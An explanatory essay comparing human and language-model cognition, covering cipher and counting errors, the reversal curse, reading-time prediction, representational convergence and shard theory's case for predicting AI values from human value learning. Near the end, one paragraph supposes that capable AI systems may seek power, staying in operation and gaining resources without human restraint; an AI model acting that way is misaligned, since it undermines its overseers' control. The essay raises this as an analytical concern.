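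ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*), people could solve every environment and leading models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

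Evidence from ARC-AGI-1 is mixed on whether models make more human-like errors as they improve. As accuracy rose, how much the models simplified in their errors came closer to the human level. But the two strongest versions produced more rules that fit some examples than people did, and more of their errors came from using the wrong feature (over 60%, compared with 45.2% for people). Their success rates on individual puzzles still matched people's only weakly. Studdiford and Lupyan also found that the most accurate models predicted people's mistakes less well on everyday scenes.

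LeGris and colleagues' strongest model solved about 81% of the puzzles, so their results can't show what happens near 100%, where few errors remain to compare. Researchers could instead reduce a strong model's reasoning effort until it solves as many puzzles as people do. GPT-OSS at medium effort came closest to this, solving 51.0% of the puzzles while people solved 59.9%. The classifiers still distinguished its errors from human ones, scoring 0.68 to 0.69.

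## Where the profiles differ: ciphers, spelling and reading times

Most of the tests so far came from research on people, so they were good at finding human weaknesses. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues warn that such tests can exaggerate the similarity between people and models, because they weren't designed to find weaknesses that only models have. The researchers started instead from the pretraining task, predicting text, and worked out what mistakes it should cause.

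### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Moving each letter back 13 places decodes any message, so an unusual message should be no harder to decode than an ordinary one.

For GPT-4, it mattered a great deal. The model decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". It decoded only 13% when the answer was a jumble like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". Other tasks with a single correct answer showed the same effect:

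| Task for GPT-4 | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common such text is. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second can't change the result. A network's estimates of the first factor are rarely exactly zero, which gives common text an advantage.

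One of the test messages contained the words "their names were chanted for security reasons". In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", a difference of one letter. Suppose a model estimates that "chanted" fits the coded word 10 times as well as "changed" does, but "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. Overall, "changed" is then favoured by 5 to 1. GPT-4 answered "changed". On sentences where an unlikely word had replaced the ordinary one, it gave the ordinary version more often than the correct one.

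By the same reasoning, models should do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. People often hide spoilers online with rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and it is over 100 times as common in internet text as rot-12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% with any other shift. For example, it decoded a rot-10 message about a university professor as "To be or not to be".

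People are partly similar, in that they do better at tasks they have practised and read probable sentences more easily. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on their tasks, but they suspect that people would be less sensitive to probability than models, because a person can apply the same rule to any shift. Someone decoding letter by letter might misread "chanted" as "changed", but would be unlikely to produce a line from Hamlet.

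### Reasoning models and rare tasks

Training a model to reason reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely.

o1 performed almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it made acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But the gap was larger on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens to decode rot-12 than rot-13, even when it was about equally accurate on both.

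Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, isolated the prior in Bayes' rule. They gave small open models random letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. The letters gave no evidence for any particular shift, but each model still had clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a shift of 3, perhaps because Julius Caesar used that shift in his cipher.

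Rare programming languages are a harder test for newer models. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave leading models 80 short problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages, even with feedback from up to five test runs. Rarity is only part of the reason, because the inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands.

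The results changed when models could edit files and run code freely. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 then solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. In Brainfuck, it often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code. It solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems when it could use this method, but only 29 when the researchers forbade it. The model had replaced a rare task, writing Brainfuck, with a common one, writing Python. People do this too, for example when they recite a list in reverse alphabetical order by sorting it alphabetically and reading it from the bottom.

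### Counting letters

In 2024, counting the r's in "strawberry" became the best-known example of an easy task that models got wrong. The usual explanation, which is incomplete, is that the model receives a few tokens, such as "st", "raw" and "berry", instead of ten letters. Digit tokens affect long sums in a similar way.

McCoy and colleagues confirmed with a spelling test that models learn how their tokens are spelled. Uzan and Pinter (2025) found in *CharBench* that the number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether models counted a letter correctly (−0.05 on average). Accuracy correlated more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and with how many times the letter occurred (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when models had to say where a letter was, and accuracy fell when the letter was inside a longer token.

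Tokens may also matter more for counting all the letters in a word. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of open models fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell only to 75%. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so length alone could explain part of the drop. But where accuracy differed clearly between English words and random strings of the same length, it was nearly always higher for the random strings, which break into shorter tokens that each hide fewer letters from the model.

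Research on the internal workings of small models points to another cause. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, could read the correct letter count from the early and middle layers. Parts of the last layers lowered the probability of that count in favour of a more probable wrong answer. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found something similar when models counted repeated words. Switching off one late part of the network changed the wrong answer, so that part helps cause the error.

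So letter counting may fail partly because, as in decoding, a likely answer competes with the correct one. Counting whole words shows this too. GPT-4 was unusually accurate for multiples of ten, and its accuracy correlated more closely with how often a number appears in text than with the number's size. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), the open model Qwen 32B answered "12" for 85% of lists with 11 items.

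People make similar errors with letters. Healy (1976) asked readers to mark every t in a passage, and they missed a disproportionate number in the word "the". Healy concluded that people read very common words in units larger than letters, which seem a lot like tokens. But people can look again and check each letter, whereas writing out the letters doesn't always help models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that models often list the letters correctly in their reasoning and still give the wrong total.

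Chatbots were still making these mistakes in 2026. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that by late 2025 leading chatbots could count the r's in "strawberry" but failed on slight variations of the question, and presents evidence that developers had trained them on the original. In April, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could answer the strawberry question, but users found that it failed on "cranberry", according to TechRadar (2026). In June, Yank-Jacobs (2026) reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that Google's AI Overview still found p's in "Google".

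People went looking for these examples, so they don't show how often the errors happen. In tests that Larni and colleagues published in October, the larger open models usually scored at least 90% on the simpler spelling tasks when the prompt included four examples. But the best of them scored only 6.75% when asked to copy the text between two character positions in a long document, a task most people would find tedious.

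### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models can learn "A is B" without learning "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who her son is.

That gap could exist only because people write much more about Tom Cruise than about his mother. To rule this out, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models learned the facts in the order they were written but could not answer the reverse question. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, a model was no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random name.

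The likely cause is how training changes a model's weights. Training on "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" makes the title more probable after the name, but doesn't make the name more probable after the title. The model can usually answer in both directions when the statement is in its input.

Reciting the alphabet backwards is a human counterpart. Most people find it hard, and they may have to run forwards from an earlier letter to work out which letter comes before Q. But the alphabet is a long sequence that people have practised in one direction, and the similarity mostly disappears for simple pairs. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, describes evidence that people who learn pairs of words recall either word from the other about equally well. Someone who has just learned who composed *Abyssal Melodies* can usually name the composer from the title and the title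 from the composer.

The 2023 results don't show whether the newest models still fail. A correct answer about Tom Cruise's mother would now be weak evidence that they don't, because the example is famous and later training text may state the fact in both directions. A reasoning model might also list likely people and check each one in the direction it learned, much as people do with the alphabet. A fair test would be to train a current model on new facts stated in one direction, then ask for the reverse without letting it write out steps.

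### Surprisal and reading times

Models can also differ from people by being too good at something. People predict upcoming words as they read, and they read a word faster when they expect it. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has 10. Smith and Levy (2013) and Shain and colleagues (2024) found that reading time follows the logarithm of probability, so each halving of a word's probability adds about the same delay.

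*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A reader who doesn't know this fact might give "Tupelo" a probability of 1/1024, which is a surprisal of 10 bits. A model that has memorised it might give the word a probability of 0.9, or 0.15 bits. If each bit added 5 milliseconds to reading time, the reader would slow down by 50 milliseconds, but the model's surprisal would predict a delay of less than 1 millisecond.

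In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. From about 2022, researchers found the opposite. Oh and Linzen show both trends in two datasets, one in which people pressed a key to reveal each word and one in which researchers tracked readers' eye movements. As models got better at predicting the next word, their fit to reading times first improved and then got worse. An earlier study by Oh and Schuler found the best fit after about two billion training tokens, roughly 1/7,500 of the number used to train Llama 3.

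Oh and Linzen attribute the decline to two kinds of memory. Models remember far more facts and phrases from training than people do, and an analysis of reading times found that proper names were much more predictable to models than to readers. Models also keep the whole text available as they process it. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities near one, while people speed up less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

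Good memory may also protect models from some human mistakes. "The old man the boat" is a grammatical sentence in which "man" is a verb, but readers usually take "the old man" as a unit and get stuck. Models' surprisal predicts only mild difficulty, possibly because models can keep several readings open at once. People are more likely than models to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", where the singular "table" interferes with the plural "keys".

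Oh and Linzen therefore propose training models on human amounts of text and limiting their memory for earlier words. One option is to make that memory fade, and another is to return to recurrent networks, which compress everything they have read into a fixed amount of space. They also suggest training models to make vaguer predictions, so that other cities get some probability in the sentence about Elvis.

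Several studies have improved models' predictions of reading times by weakening the models' access to earlier words. But Thamma and Heilbron (2025) found that a fading memory made a model's predictions of reading times worse, even though it helped the model learn language. The evidence about long-term memory is mostly correlational, so Oh and Linzen call for experiments that also measure what each reader knows.

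### Are the similarities superficial?

In *LLMs are not like you and me*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that people and networks have some things in common but thinks we can learn little from these similarities about how either works. Cars and rockets both keep passengers in a compartment separate from the engine, but they move in very different ways. According to Marcus, people understand the world through models of things like time and prices, while language models only continue text and never reliably form such models.

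He wrote the essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, and his evidence is a set of strange errors. In an illustrated list of Canadian prime ministers, GPT-5 included Jean Chrétien twice and showed William Lyon Mackenzie King as dying before he was born. When someone asked for British prime ministers with an R in their names, it left out Winston Churchill and Tony Blair.

One reply is that human error is uneven too. Most people solved Studdiford and Lupyan's stove problem when it was about coffee, but hardly anyone did when it was about stew. Even academic mathematicians often fail the abstract card task. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that people have no model of stoves or of logic. Marcus also compares GPT-5 with an adult who can look things up on Wikipedia, but most people listing prime ministers from memory would leave out many of them.

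This reply weakens the case that a strange error shows a language model has no world model. People and models both perform unevenly, but they fail on different tasks. People rarely answer a cipher by quoting Shakespeare or describe someone as dying before being born.

The success of coding agents in rare languages is harder for Marcus to explain, because the agents had to work out unfamiliar rules and apply them reliably. He might object that they succeeded because they used Python. He makes a similar point about chess, saying that one company added code to prevent illegal moves. But the agents wrote and tested their Python programs themselves, which is closer to a person working on paper.

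### What a difference shows under each explanation

The shared-data explanation predicts differences wherever text poorly records what people do or can do. People write far more in rot-13 than in rot-12, and they don't write down their pauses when reading "The old man the boat". The cipher errors therefore support the idea that models learn the statistics of text, and show that this differs from learning human abilities. A human error that is common in text but absent from a model trained only to predict that text would be evidence against the explanation.

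Under the shared-learning explanation, a difference between people and models is better evidence that they learn differently when their experience and memory limits are similar. If a model with human-like memory, trained on about as much text as a person encounters, still failed to predict reading times, that would suggest that it learns or processes language differently from people. Reversal failures are already stronger evidence of a difference in learning, since people can often use a new fact in both directions after hearing it once.

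When humans and models differ on a task, the shared-task explanation can't fully account for the error, because the task alone doesn't force it. Rot-12 is no harder than rot-13, so the gap between them must come from what the solver has practised. The task explains counting errors only in part. More letters give any solver more chances to make a mistake, but nothing about an 11-item list makes "12" a natural answer.

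If people and language models share weaknesses only by coincidence, we would expect them to differ in other ways, so a single difference tells us little. But differences in the details of a shared weakness can show that the similarity is a coincidence. For example, people miss the t in "the" and models miscount the r's in "strawberry", which looks like the same weakness. Testing both on the same words would show whether they fail on the same ones.

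## Internal representations and the order in which abilities develop

Two solvers can give the same answer for different reasons, so researchers also look at what happens inside them. Some compare internal activity between networks, or between networks and brains. Others follow a model through training to see whether it gains abilities in the same order as a child does.

### How to compare two networks from the inside

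When a network processes the word "dog", each layer's activity forms a long list of numbers, which is that layer's representation of "dog". The tenth number in one network's list may have nothing to do with the tenth in another's, so researchers compare which things each network represents as similar rather than comparing the lists number by number. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) illustrates this approach with animals.

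Suppose that two networks represent four animals, and that we list each animal's nearest neighbour, the one with the most similar representation:

| Animal | Nearest neighbour in network A | Nearest neighbour in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Cat |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Dog | Dog |
| Jellyfish | Cat | Cat |

The networks agree on three animals out of four, so their neighbour overlap is 0.75. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.33, because each animal has three possible neighbours. With more items, researchers usually list several neighbours for each. For n items and k neighbours:

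neighbour overlap = average number of shared neighbours / k
overlap expected by chance = k / (n − 1)

This measure ignores distances. In one network, the jellyfish could be slightly further from the cat than the dog is, and in the other ten times further, without changing the score. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole table of similarities, so these differences affect their scores.

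### The claim that networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks converge on a single representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Phillip Isola, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

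To test this, the team gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched a vision model's neighbours for the pictures. The highest overlap was 0.16, which is about 16 times the chance level for 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

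"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks come to represent data in similar ways. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer representations available to it, because most would fail at one task or another. A larger network is more likely to find the best of those that remain. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

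They also give a mathematical argument about networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In an idealised world, the similarity between two representations in such a network ends up as:

similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

If dogs and leads occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 8, whether the network learned from photographs or from text. This holds only if every photograph and every text records everything about an event, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real ones don't. For example, words can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and it's hard to show a belief in free speech in a photograph.

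If the hypothesis is right, the structure of the world would push any capable learner towards the same representation, which makes this a very broad shared-task explanation. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so the agreement between pictures and text may partly reflect shared human interests. The computer scientist Alexei Efros also told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design.

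### Why similarity scores rise with size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), a paper from the Swiss university EPFL, found that some measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Brbić says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* that the team began by asking why two random, untrained models should look similar at all.

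In a space with thousands of dimensions, random points end up almost equally far apart. Two untrained networks can therefore have nearly identical tables of distances. If their activity is purely random, the standard version of CKA gives a score of roughly:

CKA by chance ≈ d / (n + d)

Here d is the width of the layers (how many numbers are in each representation) and n is the number of items. With 1,024 items, the score is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. The effect is smaller in trained networks because their activity is less random, but wide networks still score higher. Neighbour overlap mostly avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on k and n.

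Depth causes a second problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304. The best of 2,304 noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of 144. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both problems make them look more alike.

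Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that each picture was paired with the wrong one. They recalculated the best match between layers, repeated this many times, and set a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is then:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as zero. The formula has the same form as kappa, the measure of shared errors, but is stricter because it subtracts an unusually high chance score instead of an average one.

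Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike in which things are close to each other, but not in the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since networks with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

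### How much do vision and language models share?

Even the agreement on neighbours may be fairly crude. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle for the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in these larger sets.

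Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100–250 words, so information missing from the captions does not fully explain the difference.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers connected all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total link length. They found that more capable models shared more links, but that the lengths of those links agreed much less.

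However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calculated that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the earlier result. They also found that overlap drops in larger sets at least partly because the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million pictures are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024.

Shi and colleagues also question the EPFL correction. In one family of language models, correcting the best match between layers turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction. It is therefore unclear whether networks converge on distances, but there is good evidence that they share broad groupings.

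### Comparing networks with brains

Huh and colleagues expected brains to fit the same pattern, because brains also have to find structure in sights and sounds. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, using CKA to compare activity in 630 networks with activity in different brain regions. The brain scans came from people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. The 594 vision models processed the same photographs, and the 36 language models read captions people had written for those photographs.

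Models that did better on standard tests resembled the brain more. The correlation between test performance and similarity to the brain was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. But the similarity scores themselves were below 0.25 for language models and below 0.1 for vision models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Some of the correlation may come from model size, since wide networks have an advantage on CKA and the language models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Repeating the analysis with shuffled photographs would show how much of it does. Gröger and colleagues also cite evidence that the choice of measure can change which models look most like the brain.

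The result for language models also provides little evidence about how the brain handles language, because the people in the scanner were looking at pictures. The 2026 conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* describes it as a match in visual meaning. Shared data might also explain the match, since the models were given captions describing what people had noticed in those same photographs.

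Even a very high similarity score would not show that a brain and a network work in the same way, because if both group giraffes with zebras, they will score as similar however each does the grouping. Researchers can switch off the parts of a model that produce its human-like answers, but these scans only record the brain activity that accompanies a picture, without showing which of that activity the person needs to recognise it.

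Shen and colleagues also tracked two families of models during training and found that similarity to the brain rose before test performance did. They first suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards greater ability. In the conference version, they describe these representations only as an early correlate of learning, which fits the evidence better. Networks may learn broad categories first, which would make them more brain-like straight away and help with difficult tests later. To show that brain-like representations are necessary, researchers would have to prevent a network from developing them and see whether it still learned.

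### Fitting the data without finding the rule

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains and large neural networks belong to the same family of learners. They compare both to evolution, which fits animals to their surroundings without understanding anything. In their view, brains and networks adjust an enormous number of connections (more than 100 trillion in the human brain) until their behaviour works, without needing to discover the simple rules behind what they see.

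They illustrate this with points on a parabola. Suppose the parabola is y = x², and a learner has seen many points between x = 0 and x = 3 but doesn't know the rule. It can estimate y at x = 2.5 by averaging the values it knows at 2.4 and 2.6, which gives 6.26, very close to the correct 6.25. At x = 10, it has no nearby points. If it falls back on the value at the closest point it knows, x = 3, it will answer 9 instead of 100.

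Interpolation means filling gaps between known examples, and extrapolation means going beyond them. Hasson and colleagues argue that interpolation is much more powerful than scientists assumed, because nearly everything a learner with enough varied experience meets will fall between things it already knows.

Hasson and colleagues give the example of FaceNet, a network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, which can also recognise people who weren't in its training data. They say it would be worse at recognising East Asian faces if its training data contained only Western ones. People have a similar weakness with faces from groups they rarely see. This overlap would come from narrow experience combined with a similar way of learning, not from copying people's mistakes. Hasson and colleagues also predict that a network trained on about 5,000 faces, roughly the number a person knows,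 would perform more like a person.

The theory fits several of the earlier results, in which performance was better on familiar problems. GPT-4 could decode common ciphers but not rare ones, and Lake and Baroni's network failed when a task required longer sequences than those it was trained on. People also do better on Wason's card task when it is about drinking ages.

It is harder to explain how people learn language from so little of it. A child's experience of language is sparse compared with a large model's training text, although children also see, touch and act. People can also apply a rule to unfamiliar cases, such as a cipher with an unusual shift. Hasson and colleagues accept that direct fitting has so far fallen short on some kinds of high-level thinking.

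### Do abilities appear in the same order?

If children and networks learn in similar ways, they might also gain abilities in a similar order. Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested this idea on Pythia, a family of open models in eight sizes. Pythia's developers had saved 154 copies of each model during training, so there were 1,232 copies to test. The tests covered number comparison, grammar, abstract patterns, and how typical an example is of its category (a sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin).

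The models improved at grammar mainly between 250 million and 7 billion training tokens, and at abstract patterns mainly between 1 billion and 20 billion. Children learn much of their grammar before starting school and keep getting better at abstract patterns through adolescence. Shah and colleagues describe the match as weak. Two abilities would appear in the same order half the time by chance. The order in the models could also depend on how the training text was ordered, which was the same for every size of model. Even if the match is real, the shared-task explanation could account for it, because harder skills take any learner longer.

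The models' main improvement in grammar began only after they had read more than a child hears in early development. Their similarity to people in number comparison and typicality became unstable after an initial improvement, and their match with human reading times declined after an early peak.

Other researchers have compared models' answers with children's. *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models that performed better on language tasks also gave more human-like patterns of answers. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. It gave 22 models that can process images the same kinds of multiple-choice questions as the children, on maths, vocabulary, sentences, theory of mind, abstract patterns and mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has turned).

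Larger models tended to find the same tasks hard as children did, but the match was much weaker for individual questions. To compare mistakes, the researchers calculated how far a model's answers to each question diverged from the children's:

divergence = sum over all options of c × log(c / m)

Here c is the share of children who chose an option, and m is the share of the model's attempts that chose it. The divergence is zero if the shares are the same. In maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models' answers were closest to those of less able children, who were often younger, and larger models' answers were closer to those of more able children.

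Some of this apparent development could come from guessing. Children who don't know an answer may spread their choices across the options, and a weak model may do the same. Checking whether children and models prefer the same wrong answers would help separate shared mistakes from shared guessing. The pattern was also missing from the vocabulary and abstract pattern tasks, and models of every size scored close to chance on mental rotation.

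In maths, the order of difficulty was very different for children and models. Children had trouble with multiplication and fractions, while the models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture, which children learn to do years earlier. Text contains plenty of worked examples of fractions, but counting objects depends on vision, where these models are weak.

Tan and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so their results don't show the order in which any one model gained its abilities. Finding that order would require copies of a model saved during training. Pythia's developers released such copies, but Tan and colleagues knew of no prominent family of vision–language models whose developers had done the same.

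## The argument for predicting AI values from human values

Some AI researchers argue that people and neural networks learn in such similar ways that we can predict what AI systems will care about from what we know about how people acquire values. Similar abilities alone wouldn't justify this prediction, since two accountants can add equally well and make the same mistakes, and one of them may still steal from the firm.

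Quintin Pope, a leading proponent of the argument, described two parts of a person's values in an interview with Filan (2023). The first is which plans come to mind. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her, and doesn't consider an explosion that throws her body clear. The second is which of the available plans the person prefers. A language model could plausibly learn the first from text, since most plans people write down are ones they would find acceptable. It's less obvious where it would learn the second.

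### The argument in four steps

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, a series of online essays, set out much of the argument, and Pope extended it the following year. It has four steps:

1. Brains and neural networks learn in similar ways. Pope made the case for this in 2023.
2. People learn most of their values during their lives, and their genes mainly shape how they learn. Alex Turner argued this in 2022.
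3. The way people acquire values is therefore evidence about how AI systems will acquire theirs. Turner and Pope drew this conclusion in 2022.
4. Few learning processes can build powerful minds, and human text narrows the range further, so AI systems will be more like us than we might expect. Pope added this in 2023.

Turner and Pope's main example in 2022 was that some people care about diamonds, so there must be some process by which a mind comes to care about a real object. They thought researchers would learn more by studying this process than by speculating about idealised machines. They did not argue that AI systems will turn out kind because people often do. Turner wanted to understand the process well enough to build a system that makes diamonds, or one that presses green buttons forever. The first three steps of the argument therefore offer a method for predicting values, and only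 the fourth predicts that the values will be human-like.

The method depends on shard theory, their account of how values form. A reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. Over time, this leaves a person with many separate learned desires, each active in certain situations. A child who eats ice cream comes to want ice cream, but usually not the brain signal that sugar sets off. If AI systems also learn this way, a model rewarded for correct answers won't necessarily end up wanting rewards. To predict what it will want, we would have to know what it was doing when it was rewarded.

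Pope also wants to study people so that developers can copy the process that gives people their values, because nobody can list everything that people value. He compares this to having a second painter copy a painting instead of photographing it. A photograph records the visible image more exactly, but the painter also reproduces things nobody thought to record, such as the texture of the brushstrokes.

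### Do brains and networks learn alike?

Pope's main evidence is that humans and language models both learn mostly by prediction. The brain predicts what it will see, hear and feel, while a language model predicts the next token. In both, a smaller amount of learning from rewards then directs how they use what they learned by prediction. AI researchers mostly arrived at this combination through trial and error, without setting out to copy the brain, so Pope takes the similarity as a sign that few other methods work as well.

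He also cites studies that compared language models with recordings of people's brains as they processed text. A simple formula could predict the recordings from a model's internal activity, and it was much more accurate when the model had been trained. In one study, the match improved when the model learned to predict several tokens ahead, which may be closer to what the brain does. But two systems can have matching activity without having learned in the same way, as the comparisons of networks with brain scans showed.

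Both kinds of learning are also noisy. Noise should favour settings where small changes to the connections do little harm, since it would keep knocking a learner out of a more delicate state. Filan asked how we know that the variation in brain activity is noise and not a signal we don't understand. Pope said he didn't know which observations had led people to think it was noise.

### From shared abilities to shared values

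The strengths and weaknesses that people and models share are further evidence for the first step of the argument. How much they support it, and what they imply about values, depends on why people and models share them.

If the cause is shared data, a model might accept believable conclusions too readily because the people who wrote its training text did. That would show that human text shapes models, which supports Pope's fourth step, but not that brains and networks learn alike. It would also be a weak basis for predicting values, because text contains cruelty as well as kindness, and a novelist can write a murderer's thoughts without sharing them. A model trained on such text could behave cruelly or kindly, depending on the prompt and on post-training. In the Psych-201 experiments, post-training made models' choices less like people's.

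The best support for the argument is that people and neural networks learn in similar ways. For example, Russin and colleagues' networks remembered more after difficult practice, as people do, without being trained to. If brains and networks also respond similarly to rewards, then what we know about how rewards shape people's values should help us predict AI systems' values. But similar learning can still produce different values. Siblings have very similar brains, yet one can grow up to love gambling while the other hates it. To predict an AI system's values, we would need to know its rewards and experiences as well as how it learns.

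The task itself is a poor source of shared values. Any capable solver will find that 147 + 255 is 402, but the question of what to want has no comparable correct answer. The main exceptions are aims that help with almost any other aim, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A capable system might seek power for this reason, as many people do, but without the kindness that restrains them. So if the shared-task explanation extends to values, it most clearly predicts power-seeking, one of the more worrying human traits.

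A coincidental similarity between people and models is no reason to expect them to have similar values. Both make mistakes with carrying in arithmetic, but if people forget the carry and models misjudge it, we can't use the similarity to predict how either would treat a stranger.

One difficulty comes from Pope's own claim that the training data largely determine a network's inductive biases. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained a network to tell whether points were inside a circle. After training, small changes to the network's connections tended to resize the whole circle rather than make an exception for a single point. The data had shaped how the network would learn next. Filan pointed out that if Pope is right, people and networks should differ a great deal, because they learn from such different data.

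Pope accepted that some parts would differ, but replied that different kinds of data can lead to similar results. His most striking example is that blind people's moral values are much like everyone else's, even though they lack one of the main sources of human experience and evolution probably did little to prepare the brain for blindness. He concluded that morality is surprisingly easy to learn from varied data. However, blind people have the same inborn rewards as sighted people, and they grow up in families and talk to others. The example therefore can't show that people would develop similar values without those inborn rewards, which is closer to a language model's situation than missing one sense is.

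### How much do genes contribute?

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues for the second step by comparing the brain to a trained network. Engineers can't easily find the part of a network that represents trees. It is similarly hard for the genome to specify where a brain will represent death, because each person learns the concept separately and may store it in a different place. Genes therefore probably can't contain instructions to detect thoughts of death and make people afraid. If they can't, they also can't directly specify many other values.

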